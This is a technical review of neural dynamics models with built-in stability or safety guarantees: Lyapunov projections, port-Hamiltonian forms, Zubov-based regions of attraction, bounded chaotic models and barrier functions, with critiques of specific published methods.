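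*Learning a Stable Dynamic System with a Lyapunov Energy Function for Demonstratives* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) and *Stabilizing Dynamic Systems through Neural Network Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) present two neural methods from one Beijing group. Their mean area errors are 4.83 × 10⁵ and 4.31 × 10⁵ mm², compared with 8.18 × 10⁵ for SEDS and 5.72 × 10⁵ for CLF-DM. The errors for these two baselines are hundreds of times larger than in Saveriano's test, so absolute errors cannot be compared across the two protocols. CLF-DM's error relative to SEDS's also differs, at 45% in Saveriano's test and 70% in the Beijing group's. CLF-DM has the lower error in both, but a percentage improvement reported under one protocol shouldn't be expected to hold under the other.

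### Polynomials

*Learning Lyapunov-Stable Polynomial Dynamical Systems through Imitation* (Abyaneh and Lin, 2023) uses polynomials for both f and V. If the vector b lists powers of the state variables and the matrix Q is positive semidefinite, the polynomial bᵀQb is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. A matrix condition on V and another on −dV/dt therefore constrain the signs of both at every state, without a projection or a search for violations.

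Their mean squared error on a robot arm's pick-and-place task was 0.021, against 0.094 for SEDS, and on a long sine-shaped motion it was 0.111 against 0.234. SEDS did slightly better on a third task, a parabola-like curve, with 0.152 against 0.176.

The matrix conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since some polynomials are non-negative without being sums of squares. Searching for f and V together is also nonconvex, so the solver may miss the best pair. The 2011 example shows that a stable polynomial system may have no polynomial V of any degree.

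### A convex function after a warp

With Manek and Kolter's optional warp, an invertible network F, the Lyapunov function is

V(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) + ε‖x‖².

The last term, which uses the unwarped state, can indeed create a critical point that neither term has alone.

For example, let F(x) = (x₁, x₂ − 10 sin x₁), which is smooth and invertible, and use the squared length as the convex function. With ε = 0.1,

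V = x₁² + (x₂ − 10 sin x₁)² + 0.1(x₁² + x₂²).

The first two terms together have a single critical point, at the origin, and form a curved valley along the wave x₂ = 10 sin x₁. Past the wave's crest, the valley floor comes back toward the x₁ axis, so moving outward along it reduces the distance from the origin. In that direction, the last term decreases while the sum of the first two increases. Their slopes cancel near (2.77, 3.27), where V has a second minimum and no velocity satisfies the Lyapunov condition.

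For this family of warps, a second minimum appears once the wave's amplitude exceeds about 7.5 if ε = 0.1, or about 68 if ε = 0.001. A small ε makes a second minimum unlikely in practice, but still possible. Replacing the last term of V with ε‖F(x) − F(0)‖² fixes this. V is then a convex function of F(x) with one minimum, and if the Jacobian of F is invertible everywhere, V has no critical point except the origin.

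### The squared length of a learned map

A simpler option is to drop the convex network and set V(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ(0)‖², where Φ is an invertible network with as many outputs as inputs. V is then the squared distance from x to the goal, measured in the coordinates that Φ defines. *Let the Dynamics Flow* uses this form.

The guarantee is strongest if Φ is bi-Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches every distance by a factor between two positive constants μ and L. V then lies between μ²‖x‖² and L²‖x‖², as exponential stability requires. The length of ∇V is also at least 2μ√V, so ∇V is zero only at the goal.

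Such a map can be built from residual layers x + m(x), with weights limited so that moving x by a distance d changes m(x) by at most qd, where q < 1. Each layer then scales distances by at least μ = 1 − q and at most L = 1 + q. Stacking layers makes the map more flexible, but their constants multiply. Five layers with q = 0.5 can give L/μ = 3⁵ = 243, which is the overshoot factor in the exponential bound. Representing the quadratic x₁² + 8x₂² requires a ratio of only √8, about 2.8.

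Zhang and colleagues' 2023 method uses a residual layer without such a limit on the weights. It sets y = Φ(x), chooses a velocity dy/dt that shrinks ‖y‖, and converts this to a robot velocity using the inverse Jacobian of Φ. The Jacobian of x + m(x) is singular only where the Jacobian of m has an eigenvalue of exactly −1, which Zhang and colleagues call highly unlikely. That is reasonable for a single state, but the eigenvalues vary from state to state. In one dimension, y = x − 2 tanh x has slope −1 at the origin and nearly +1 far away, so its slope must be zero somewhere between. It also maps x = 1.915 to the same point as the goal, so V is zero there too. Their network uses a piecewise-linear activation in this layer, so the slope could change sign without ever being zero, but the map would still send different states to the same point. They report no such failure on the handwriting data,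 but their proof doesn't exclude one.

Their experiments also show that the warp alone may not be flexible enough. When they fixed dy/dt = −y and trained only the warp, the model failed to reproduce the letter G. Their main version learns dy/dt with a second network and applies Manek and Kolter's projection in the warped coordinates.

Warps can also produce very high speeds. Where Φ shrinks distances tenfold, a given velocity in y corresponds to ten times that velocity in x. In *Stable Motion Primitives via Imitation and Contrastive Learning*, Pérez-Dattari and Kober (2023) ran an earlier warp-based method, SDS-EF, and found speeds of up to 382 mm/s in regions without data, although the demonstrations never exceeded about 40 mm/s. A lower limit on μ caps this amplification.

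The 2024 method of Zhang and colleagues avoids invertible maps by using V = (g(x) + δ)‖x‖², where g is any network with positive output and δ is a small constant. This V is positive away from the goal, but it can have other critical points. For example, if g is high on a ring around the goal and falls faster than 1/‖x‖² outside it, V has another valley beyond the ring. The velocity formula divides by the length of ∇V, and Zhang and colleagues do not show that ∇V is nonzero away from the goal, so their proof of global stability has a gap. Their method had the lowest errors of the four they compared, but a bi-Lipschitz Φ is a better choice for someone who also needs the proof.

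### Port-Hamiltonian form

The projection can be left out entirely if the model is written as

f(x) = (J(x) − R(x))∇H(x).

A port-Hamiltonian model writes the dynamics as ẋ = (J − R)∇H, where H is a learned energy, J is an antisymmetric matrix (Jᵀ = −J), and R is a symmetric positive semidefinite matrix that represents friction. Because ∇HᵀJ∇H is always zero, dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H ≤ 0, so H serves as the Lyapunov function for any values of the weights. Its level sets can also bound safe sets.

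The pendulum fits this form exactly. Its energy gradient is ∇H = (sin x₁, x₂), and with J = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] and R = [[0, 0], [0, 1]] the formula gives (x₂, −sin x₁ − x₂). In the upright position, ∇H and the velocity are both zero, as in the real pendulum, whereas Manek and Kolter's model cannot stay at rest there. The formula does not divide by ‖∇H‖², so it stays smooth near the equilibrium if the networks are smooth.

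The resulting guarantee is weaker. If R is only semidefinite, as it is for the pendulum, proving convergence requires LaSalle's principle. Guaranteeing a convergence rate requires stronger assumptions, such as R being at least r times the identity matrix and H being the squared length of a bi-Lipschitz map with lower Lipschitz constant μ. Then ‖∇H‖² ≥ 4μ²H, so dH/dt ≤ −4rμ²H.

This form still requires choosing a suitable shape for the certificate H. With H = x₁² + 8x₂², the matrix example has constant factors J = [[0, 0.125], [−0.125, 0]] and a positive definite R = [[0.5, −0.125], [−0.125, 0.0625]]. With H = x₁² + x₂², no valid choice of J and R gives the velocity (3, −1) at (1, 1), because H increases in that direction. The network also has to output more values. For an eight-link pendulum, which has 16 state variables, J and R together have 256 free entries at every state.

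### Constraints that give way

Some methods keep a simple V and relax the condition on it instead. Saveriano's ESDS adds the level s of a virtual energy tank to half the squared distance from the goal, so that V = ½‖x‖² + s. The velocity is −x plus a learned term. While the learned term carries the robot away from the goal, s falls, and it can rise again when the robot moves back toward the goal. If s reaches zero, the method suppresses the outward part of the learned term and the robot heads for the goal. Saveriano sets the tank's initial level from the demonstration that uses the most energy.

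ESDS has the lowest area error in the table and still has a proof of convergence. However, the velocity now depends on both the position and s, and therefore on the motion so far. That is acceptable in a motion planner, but in a dynamics model of a physical machine, s would be an extra state variable that nobody can measure.

Numerical tolerances also relax the stability conditions, though less visibly. Abyaneh and Lin acknowledge that their stability guarantee can fail for very complex models if the optimisation tolerance or the regularisation is badly set. Their printed conditions need some slack, because they require dV/dt to be strictly negative in a basis that includes the constant 1, and therefore at every state, but dV/dt is zero at the goal, where the velocity is zero. An engineer should check the matrices the solver returns before relying on the proof.

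Li and Mitrai impose the Lyapunov condition only at the data points. Their method writes each equation of motion, and the Lyapunov function V, as a short sum of terms from a fixed list. In their pendulum experiment, the list has ten candidates, including x₂, x₂² and sin x₁. A yes-or-no variable determines whether each term is included, which makes training a mixed-integer optimisation problem that a standard solver can solve to global optimality. Solving the pendulum problem took 2.7 seconds.

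They also limited the number of terms in V, with a result similar to the matrix example. The pendulum's energy needs three terms: a constant, cos x₁ and x₂². With one term allowed, the solver reported that no solution exists. With two, it found a V and a model that satisfied the Lyapunov constraints at every data point, but the model's equations of motion were wrong, even though the data had no noise.

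An explicit formula for V has the advantage that a global optimiser can check it afterwards over the whole domain. The check covers the learned equations, and it may reveal a weak certificate. In their second experiment the system is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁³,  dx₂/dt = −x₂ − 3x₁ − 2x₂³.

From noiseless data, Li and Mitrai recovered V = 0.556(x₁² + x₂²). This function decreases everywhere, but along the line x₁ = −x₂ its rate of decrease is proportional to x₁⁴, which is too slow near the origin to satisfy dV/dt ≤ −αV for any positive α. The function 3x₁² + x₂² satisfies dV/dt ≤ −2V for the same system. Both functions are compatible with a perfect fit, so fitting the data does not favour the second one.

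With noise of standard deviation 0.03 added to this data, their method still selected the correct terms, but the two baselines did not. At 0.05, it selected five of the six correct terms. The constraint seems to have helped, though the comparison used only one trajectory and ran the baselines with default settings.

The least strict option is to encourage stability with a penalty during training. Pérez-Dattari and Kober train an ordinary network on the demonstrations and treat the output of a hidden layer as warped coordinates y. A second loss penalises differences between the motion of y and that of a simple stable system, at states sampled from the robot's workspace. A further term keeps successive values of y apart, so that the network cannot satisfy the penalty by mapping every state to one point. The motion would be provably stable if the match were exact at every state and no other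 state had the same y as the goal. Training only makes the mismatch small at the sampled states, so it does not prove stability.

They instead tested convergence by simulating all 30 LASA motions from 1,225 starting states each. With the penalty, all 36,750 trajectories came within 1 mm of the goal, whereas 36.5% failed to do so without it. If the starting states had been drawn at random, this result would put the failure rate with the penalty below about 1 in 12,000 with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence of convergence within the tested workspace, and the method keeps the robot there by clipping any step that would leave it.

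Accuracy was very similar with and without the penalty. The comparison is fair because the two networks were otherwise identical. Abyaneh and Lin's table shows a much larger difference on the sine-shaped motion, with an error of 1.650 for an unconstrained network and 0.111 for their stable polynomial. That difference doesn't measure the effect of the constraint, because a network and a polynomial differ in much more than stability.

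Pérez-Dattari and Kober also tried their method on drawings in which the pen crosses its own path. A velocity field over positions can't reproduce these, because the crossing point would need two velocities. With only position as its state, the penalised model failed to reach the goal from 9.3% of the starting states (the paper's table labels this figure as successes, but the text makes clear that it counts failures). When they added the pen's velocity to the state, every trajectory converged. A hard constraint would have made the position-only model converge too, and the only sign of the problem would have been a poor fit to the drawings.

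## Systems that do not settle at one point from everywhere

Many real systems converge to an equilibrium only from nearby states. Others end in a repeating cycle or never settle. A model with global stability built in cannot match such a system everywhere, even with more data and longer training.

### A system that converges only from |x| below 1

The system

dx/dt = −x + x³

has one state variable. If |x| is below 1, the linear term is larger and the state decays to zero. Above 1 the cubic term is larger and the state runs away. At x = 1 and x = −1 the two terms cancel, so these are unstable equilibria, and the origin's region of attraction is the interval between them.

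With V = x² and α = 0.5, the Lyapunov condition 2x·f ≤ −0.5x² requires f ≤ −0.25x at every positive x. At x = 1.2, the model's velocity must therefore be −0.30 or less, and the model predicts that the state returns to the origin. Starting from the same point, the real system has a velocity of +0.528, and its state becomes infinite at t ≈ 0.59.

No choice of V or α brings the error at x = 1.2 below 0.528. V rises from zero at the origin and has no other critical point, so its slope is positive for every positive x. For the product of that slope and f to be negative, f must be negative, but the real velocity is positive beyond x = 1.

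Inside the region of attraction, the error depends on α. With V = x², the real system satisfies the condition wherever x² ≤ 1 − α/2, which for α = 0.5 means |x| up to 0.866. For |x| between 0.866 and 1, the model has to converge faster than the real system. With α = 0.02, the limit is 0.995. A globally stable model can therefore be accurate over nearly the whole region of attraction, even though its stability proof does not hold for the real system outside that region.

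### Why the error appears at the edge

In two or more dimensions, the edge of the region of attraction is a curve or surface that no trajectory of the real system crosses, but in a globally stable model, every trajectory that starts outside the region must cross that edge to reach the equilibrium.

The Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time shows that no choice of V lets the model match the real system everywhere. The edge of its region of attraction is a closed loop, and a state on the loop keeps going around it. V returns to its starting value after each lap, so its real rate of change, ∇V·f*, averages zero over the lap. The model's rate of change must be −αV or lower at every point on the loop. The two rates therefore differ, on average over the lap, by at least α times the average of V, however large the network is.

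Harting and colleagues saw the consequence when they trained Manek and Kolter's model on this oscillator. In some places the model had high error that a shortage of data could not explain, and its trajectories flowed inward across the true edge.

### A Lyapunov function that reaches one at the edge

Their remedy uses an idea from the Soviet mathematician V. I. Zubov. Zubov's equation fixes how fast V falls at each state, and V reaches 1 exactly at the edge of the region of attraction. Harting and colleagues use the variant

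∇V·f = −φ(x)(1 − V²),

where φ is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere.

For the cubic system, V = x²/(2 − x²) with φ = x² solves the equation. This V is 0 at the origin and 1 at x = ±1. At x = 1.2 it is 2.57, so 1 − V² is negative and the equation makes V rise, as it does in the real system.

To build the equation into a model, Harting and colleagues train three networks: a nominal field f̂, a function V, and a function ω that is positive away from the equilibrium. With n for the unit vector along ∇V, the model is

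f = f̂ − (n·f̂)n − ω(1 − V²)n.

The first two terms keep the part of f̂ tangent to the level set of V, as in Manek and Kolter's formula when its correction is active. The last term replaces the fixed minimum speed αV/‖∇V‖ with a learned speed whose sign depends on V. The cubic example has no tangent direction, so f = −ω(1 − V²). With the V above and ω = x(2 − x²)²/4 for positive x, this gives exactly −x + x³, which is +0.528 at x = 1.2.

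Unlike Manek and Kolter's inequality, this is an equality at every state, which makes the region of attraction exact. Along the model's trajectories, the rate of change of V has the opposite sign to 1 − V²:

- Where V is below 1, V falls until the state reaches the equilibrium.
- Where V equals 1, V stays constant, so no trajectory crosses.
- Where V is above 1, V rises, so the state never enters the region.

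The set {V < 1} is therefore the model's whole region of attraction, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function usually identifies only part of that region. The proof requires f to be locally Lipschitz and V to have no critical point except the equilibrium. If V, ω‖∇V‖ and the squared distance to the equilibrium are also of comparable size near the equilibrium, convergence there is exponential.

An engineer can read the set {V < 1} as an operating region for the model, though the real region may be smaller.

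### What the approximation theorem assumes

An exact region of attraction would be of little use if the formula could not represent the real dynamics. Harting and colleagues prove that it can, under these assumptions:

- The real field f* is continuously differentiable on the region of attraction, and three times so near the equilibrium.
- The linear approximation of f* at the equilibrium is itself stable, meaning that all its eigenvalues have negative real parts.
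- The three networks can approximate any admissible f̂, ω and V, together with the gradient of V, as closely as desired.

Then, with suitable weights, f can match f* to within any given tolerance on any closed and bounded part of the region of attraction that has the equilibrium in its interior.

The proof needs a target function V for the networks to approximate. Harting and colleagues define V as the hyperbolic tangent of the converse theorem's integral of squared distance over all future time. Near the edge, the integral grows without limit, so V tends to 1. For the cubic system, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), and its hyperbolic tangent is the x²/(2 − x²) used above.

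The model's error then has three parts, which come from the nominal field, the speed ω(1 − V²), and the direction n. Near the equilibrium, ∇V is almost zero, so a tiny error in it can turn n by a large angle. This has a limited effect on the velocity because f* is also small there. Harting and colleagues show that ‖f*‖/‖∇V‖ stays bounded, so the resulting velocity error is at most a constant times the error in ∇V.

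Harting and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, no existing architecture for V can approximate every admissible function and also rule out extra critical points. The networks they train therefore do not meet the theorem's assumption, so the theorem does not yet cover them.

Their architecture may not rule out extra critical points either. It appends coordinates S(x) to the state x and applies a positive convex function to the longer vector. They state that this satisfies the gradient condition, but a function that is convex in the longer vector can still have several minima in x. For example, with one state variable, S(x) = sin x and the convex function 0.01x² + s² give V = 0.01x² + sin²x. This V has a second minimum near x = 3.11, where V is about 0.1, and nearby model trajectories would settle there instead of at the origin. Anyone who relies on the proof should therefore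 search {V < 1} for other zeros of ∇V after training.

By a further theorem, the volume where the two regions of attraction differ can be made as small as desired if f is close enough to f* on a set containing both regions and neither gradient vanishes at the edge. The theorem gives no figure for "close enough", so it cannot by itself certify a particular trained model.

### Training and tests on three systems

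Harting and colleagues adjust the edge of the learned region, {V < 1}, with two extra losses computed from recorded trajectories. If a trajectory starts inside the region and leaves, training raises V at its starting state. If one starts outside and enters, training lowers V there. Both losses are zero when the learned edge is correct, and neither requires labeling the starting states as stable or unstable. The entry loss also discourages shrinking the region, which could otherwise lower the main loss because that loss counts only trajectories that start inside.

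For the reversed Van der Pol oscillators (μ = 1 and the stiffer μ = 3) and the two generators, they sampled starting states uniformly from an area containing the true region of attraction, simulated each system, and cut off trajectories that diverged. In the table, precision is the share of sampled states inside the learned region whose trajectories converge in the real system. The coverage column is calculated from their precision and F1 scores.

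| System | Model | Mean trajectory error | Median trajectory error | Precision | True region covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, μ = 1 | Harting and colleagues | 0.053 | 0.004 | 1.000 | 99% |
| | Manek and Kolter | 0.392 | 0.189 | | |
| Van der Pol, μ = 3 | Harting and colleagues | 0.096 | 0.015 | 0.993 | 94% |
| | Manek and Kolter | 0.266 | 0.121 | | |
| Two generators | Harting and colleagues | 0.083 | 0.035 | 1.000 | 81% |
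| | Manek and Kolter | 0.076 | 0.002 | | |

The relative errors given earlier for the stiffer oscillator and the generators are separate results from the same work, and the two models rank in the same order on both sets.

On both oscillators the globally stable model is clearly worse. Part of its error inside the region may come from the diverging trajectories in the data. It cannot fit them, and training on them changes the weights it uses everywhere else. The locally stable model's mean error is several times its median, so a few trajectories must account for much of it. These trajectories probably start near the edge or in places with little data, since the field error was largest where trajectories rarely went.

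On the generators the result reverses, with similar means but a much lower median for the globally stable model. The equations are

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −0.5x₂ − (sin(x₁ + π/3) − sin(π/3)).

The state (π/3, 0), on the edge of the region of attraction, is an equilibrium like the origin, so the real field is nearly zero around it. At (1.3, 0), a little beyond the edge, the state accelerates outward at only 0.15, so a small change to the field makes the system globally stable. On the Van der Pol loop, the state never stops, and at (2, 0), close to the loop, its speed is 2. Harting and colleagues add that Manek and Kolter's model has an easier task because it fits the dynamics without also having to locate an edge.

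The model with the false proof is therefore the better predictor for the generators. It may be a sensible choice if an engineer only needs forecasts from states well inside the region. It would be a bad choice for deciding how large a disturbance the generators can survive, because it predicts recovery from any disturbance.

A precision of 0.993 on the stiffer oscillator means that the real system diverges from about 7 in every 1,000 sampled states in the learned region, although the model provably converges from them. The samples for the other two systems contained no such states, but a thin strip of them could still lie between the sampled points. The generators' learned region leaves out nearly a fifth of the true one, which is a cautious error.

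All three systems have two state variables and were simulated with no reported noise. A uniform sample can cover the edge densely in two dimensions but not in sixteen, where the learned edge would depend much more on how V generalises.

### Several equilibria, cycles and other sets

Some systems have more than one resting point. The system dx/dt = x − x³ settles at 1 or −1 depending on where it starts, with an unstable equilibrium between them at 0. A model whose V has a single minimum cannot represent this. A port-Hamiltonian model can if its energy H has several minima. Setting H = (x² − 1)²/4 and friction to one gives dx/dt = −dH/dx = x − x³.

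The Van der Pol oscillator in its usual time direction settles on a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby trajectories approach. The engineer often knows that a cycle exists, because the machine or organism oscillates by itself, but not what shape it has. Takeishi and Kawahara, in *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets*, therefore put a simple shape such as a circle into a space of learned coordinates and train an invertible network to deform it into the real cycle. Their model computes a velocity as follows:

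1. An invertible network φ maps the state x to new coordinates z.
2. A nominal network gives a velocity in those coordinates.
3. Outside the chosen shape, Manek and Kolter's correction makes a function V decrease. V is now zero on the whole shape and grows with the distance from z to the nearest point of it.
4. On the shape, a further correction removes the velocity component perpendicular to it, so that the state cannot leave.
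5. The model converts the velocity back to the original coordinates.

For the last step, Takeishi and Kawahara print the formula φ⁻¹(velocity), but φ⁻¹ maps positions. To convert a velocity, an implementation needs the inverse of φ's Jacobian. The printed formula can move the equilibrium. For example, if φ(x) = x + 1 and the velocity in the new coordinates is −z, the equilibrium z = 0 corresponds to x = −1, but the printed formula gives dx/dt = −x − 2, whose equilibrium is x = −2.

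The construction also assumes a convex shape, and a circle is not convex. The centre of the circle has no single nearest point on it, so V has no gradient there. Any closed orbit in the plane surrounds an equilibrium, here at the centre, so the real velocity nearby is close to zero. But if V is proportional to the squared distance from a circle of radius r, the condition requires an outward speed of almost αr/2 just beside the centre. Setting α = 0 removes this requirement, but V then need not decrease.

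They trained the model on the Van der Pol oscillator with μ = 2, using states and velocities from a rectangular grid. The learned cycle resembled the real one, and the model's long-run error was well below that of the same network without the corrections. When they left out φ, V could not take the shape of the cycle.

Their most ambitious test was the flow of a fluid past a cylinder, where a steady wake becomes unstable and turns into a regular series of vortices. They compressed each image of the flow from 89,351 numbers to 26 and trained on the early growth of the vortices, before the full cycle appeared. When started near the full cycle, their model kept oscillating plausibly, with a small phase error. Neither the unconstrained model nor a model with a stable equilibrium reproduced the cycle.

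The model predicted behaviour that was not in its training data, which shows how much correct prior knowledge can add. The evidence consists of pictures of the flow, with no numerical error reported. The formal guarantee is narrower than the pictures suggest, because the printed condition constrains only two of the 26 coordinates, which must lie on a circle. It also allows the model to come to rest at a point on that circle.

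Another of their examples has an imposed property that the real system lacks. The system

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₂),  dx₂/dt = x₁²

is at rest everywhere on the line x₁ = 0, and Takeishi and Kawahara treat the whole line as stable. But x₁² + (x₂ − 1)² is constant along every trajectory, so the state moves along an arc of a circle centred at (0, 1). From a state just beside (0, −5), it travels out to a distance of 6 from the line before it returns to the line near (0, 7). Trajectories do end on the line, but its lower part repels them. No V that is zero on the whole line can decrease along such a path. Takeishi and Kawahara nevertheless present the learned V as a success because it falls toward the line. That was bound to happen, since the model's V falls toward the line for any weights.

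### Chaotic systems that stay bounded

In a chaotic system, states that start almost together soon end up far apart, so nobody can predict the exact state far ahead. In many chaotic physical systems, such as turbulent fluids, trajectories still stay in a bounded part of the state space, on a set called a strange attractor. A useful model should also stay bounded and visit states as often as the real system does. Unconstrained networks often fail at this because small errors build up until the predictions grow without limit.

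Goertzen, Tang and Azizan (2025), in *ECO*, build boundedness into a network that predicts the next state w_{t+1} from the current state w_t. Their V is a quadratic function, (w − w_c)ᵀQ(w − w_c), with a learned centre w_c and a learned positive definite matrix Q. They impose one inequality:

V(w_{t+1}) ≤ α[V(w_t) + ReLU(c − V(w_t))], with α between 0 and 1.

If V(w_t) is above c, the ReLU term is zero and V must shrink by the factor α. If V(w_t) is below c, the bracket equals c, so the next state can be anywhere with V at most αc. Every trajectory therefore enters the ellipsoid {V ≤ c} and stays there. With α = 0.99, a trajectory starting at V = 10c enters within about 230 steps. Inside the ellipsoid, the model can cycle, wander or behave chaotically.

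When a prediction violates the inequality, a correction layer moves it to the surface where V equals the permitted value b. The layer does not return the nearest point on that surface, although Goertzen and colleagues call it a projection. Take V = w₁² + 100w₂² and a prediction of (1, 0.1), for which V = 2. If b is just below 2, a tiny shift would be enough, but the printed formula moves the prediction to about (1.41, 0.014). Shrinking the prediction toward the centre by the factor √(b/V) would meet the same limit without the jump. The proof would still hold, because it uses only the fact that V equals b after the correction.

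The model blends the original and corrected predictions with a smooth switch so that training can use gradients. The blend can slightly exceed b. At the steepness Goertzen and colleagues use, the excess is below 0.9%, and they prove that any α below 0.9913 compensates for it.

A large enough ellipsoid would satisfy the inequality but give no information about the attractor, so the training loss also penalises the ellipsoid's volume. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three state variables, a simulated trajectory of 40,000 steps stayed bounded and traced the shape of the real attractor. The learned ellipsoid enclosed it closely.

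Goertzen and colleagues compared the model with the same kind of network without the layer. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic equation in one space dimension, the unconstrained network blew up within 2,000 steps. On a two-dimensional turbulent flow, its values grew far beyond the attractor within 10,000 steps. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and real distributions of values at individual grid points, which is zero when the distributions are identical. The layer reduced the divergence from 0.627 to 0.021 on the first equation and from 0.141 to 0.062 on the flow.

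The unconstrained runs had left the attractor, so these figures mostly measure the effect of the blow-up. They don't show that the layer improves the dynamics inside the ellipsoid. A crude limit on the size of the predictions might also have prevented the blow-up, but Goertzen and colleagues did not test one. Still, boundedness is a much weaker assumption than convergence to a point, and it is reasonable for these systems. A single recorded trajectory that stayed outside the ellipsoid would show that the ellipsoid is wrong for the real system.

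### Signs in the data that a global property is wrong

If a Lyapunov function V decreases along every trajectory, the system can never return to a state it has left. A recording that returns to an earlier state, within measurement error, and then follows the same path again therefore rules out global stability, whatever V is chosen. This check requires a recording of the full state. For example, a pendulum recorded only by its angle revisits the same angles while it is coming to rest.

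A velocity near zero far from the supposed equilibrium is another warning, because a globally stable model has nonzero velocity at every other state. There may be a second equilibrium nearby, as at x = 1 in the cubic system or at (π/3, 0) in the generators, or the model may only be converging slowly. To check, the engineer can start a few more runs close to that state, on different sides of it, and see whether they all end in the same place.

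Runs that diverge are the clearest evidence that a system does not settle at one point from every starting state. They are also the easiest evidence to lose, because laboratories stop a machine when it leaves its normal range, and whoever prepares the data may delete the run as a failure. Harting and colleagues could locate the edges of their regions because they kept the first part of such runs.

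The engineer can lower α and retrain. In the cubic system, with V = x², the smallest possible error at x = 0.95 is 0.145 for α = 0.5 and disappears once α is below about 0.195. At x = 1.2, it falls only from 0.828 to 0.528 as α approaches zero. If an error remains with a very small α and a more flexible V, in a part of the state space with plenty of data, this suggests that the property itself is false there.

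None of these checks can detect problems outside the region the recordings cover. If every run of the cubic system starts between −0.8 and 0.8, the real velocities satisfy the condition for V = x² and α = 0.5 at every data point. The constrained model can then fit the data perfectly, even though its proof of global stability does not hold for the real system from x = 1 outward.

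## Keeping the model inside a safe set

Many machines only have to stay within certain limits, such as a drone's flight limits or a reactor's maximum temperature, and never need to settle at one point. If the safe set is {h ≥ 0}, the barrier condition ∇h·f ≥ −γh is linear in the velocity f, like the Lyapunov condition, so the same projection can enforce it.

### The projection for a barrier function

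The derivation is the same as for the Lyapunov condition, except that the correction now adds a multiple of ∇h, just large enough to make ∇h·f = −γh. The result is

f = f̂ + ∇h · ReLU(−∇h·f̂ − γh) / ‖∇h‖²

Let the safe set be the disc of radius 1, with h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². At the boundary state (1, 0), h = 0 and ∇h = (−2, 0). Suppose the nominal network outputs f̂ = (0.3, 0.2), which points out of the disc. Dividing −∇h·f̂ = 0.6 by ‖∇h‖² = 4 and multiplying by ∇h gives the correction (−0.3, 0). Adding this to f̂ gives the model's output, f = (0, 0.2), which is tangent to the boundary. If f̂ matched the real dynamics at this state, the real system crosses the boundary there with an outward speed of 0.3.

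The gradient of h is zero at the centre of the disc. This is harmless because h = 1 there, so every velocity satisfies the condition. The code only needs a guard against dividing zero by zero.

The correction starts before the state reaches the boundary. On the x₁ axis the model's outward speed can be at most γ(1 − x₁²)/(2x₁), so an outward speed of 0.3 triggers the correction from x₁ = 0.744 with γ = 1, and from x₁ = 0.970 with γ = 10. A large γ therefore distorts the model in less of the interior, but it also requires a short time step. Wherever the correction is active, a forward Euler step of length Δt changes h to (1 − γΔt)h − Δt²‖f‖², so the state leaves the disc if γΔt exceeds 1. As in the Lyapunov case, even a short step along the tangent ends slightly outside the disc.

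A limit on a position needs more care. For a pendulum with angle x₁, angular velocity x₂ and the angle limit h = c − x₁, ∇h is (−1, 0), so the projection can only change dx₁/dt. If the pendulum reaches the limit with x₂ = 0.5, the projection sets dx₁/dt to zero but leaves x₂ at 0.5, although the two should be equal.

High-order barrier functions avoid this contradiction. *On the Forward Invariance of Neural ODEs* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies them to neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which are networks that output a rate of change. For the pendulum, the method defines a second function, ψ = dh/dt + γ₁h = −x₂ + γ₁(c − x₁), and requires dψ/dt ≥ −γ₂ψ. This limits the angular acceleration and leaves dx₁/dt = x₂ unchanged. The safe set is smaller because the state must also satisfy ψ ≥ 0. With γ₁ = 2 and 0.1 radians left before the limit, the angular velocity can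 be at most 0.2. The constraint adds this braking to the model even if the real pendulum has no brake.

### Why the distortion is dangerous

Suppose the real system starts at the centre of the disc and drifts to the right at a constant speed of 0.3. It leaves the disc after 3.3 time units. A constrained model with γ = 1 matches it up to x₁ = 0.744 and then slows down. When the real system crosses the boundary, the model is at x₁ = 0.90. After 10 time units, the real system is at x₁ = 3, while the model is still inside the disc and will never leave it.

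When a stability constraint distorts a model, the error can be harmless. In the earlier matrix example, the Lyapunov projection changed velocities over a third of the plane, but the real system converged anyway. At the boundary of a safe set, however, the barrier projection changes only velocities that lead out of the set. Every measurement it overrides there shows the real system leaving the set, which is what the engineer most needs to know.

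The problem may barely show in the fitting error. If 20 of 10,000 recorded velocities lie on the boundary and have an outward component of 0.3, and the model fits everything else perfectly, the root-mean-square error is only 0.013. A controller trained in this model would also learn that pushing against the boundary has no bad consequences.

The conflict is larger at states recorded outside the disc, if the condition also applies there. At (1.2, 0), h is −0.44, so the condition with γ = 1 requires the state to move inward at a speed of at least 0.18, but the real system is moving outward at 0.3. This larger conflict does not appear if the training data end at the boundary.

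An engineer can check for motion out of the safe set without any model, by computing ∇h·(dx/dt) at each recorded state near the boundary. If a value is below zero by clearly more than measurement noise explains, the set is not invariant for the real system. A model trained with penalties, which the tutorial *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) calls soft constraints, can also show some of this evidence. If the recorded velocities point outward, the model can still reproduce them, and the penalty then stays above zero.

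### Plans for a robot to follow

The objection does not apply when the vector field is a command. In *Learning Complex Motion Plans using Neural ODEs with Safety and Stability Guarantees* (2023), Nawaz, Li and colleagues teach a robot arm periodic tasks such as wiping and stirring. They fit an unconstrained neural ODE to a few demonstrations and use it to generate a target trajectory. While the robot moves, they solve a small optimisation problem about 1,000 times a second to find the smallest correction to the learned velocity that satisfies two conditions. A Lyapunov condition on the squared distance to the current target point brings the robot back after a disturbance, and a barrier condition keeps it away from obstacles.

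The demonstrations did not include the obstacles, so the correction is meant to depart from the data. The proof covers the planned velocity, but Nawaz and colleagues note that the robot's actual velocity may differ. The two conditions can also conflict. If an obstacle lies directly between the robot and its target, the Lyapunov condition requires the robot to approach the target and the barrier condition forbids it. The designer then has to relax one condition, and it should be the Lyapunov condition, which guarantees convergence.

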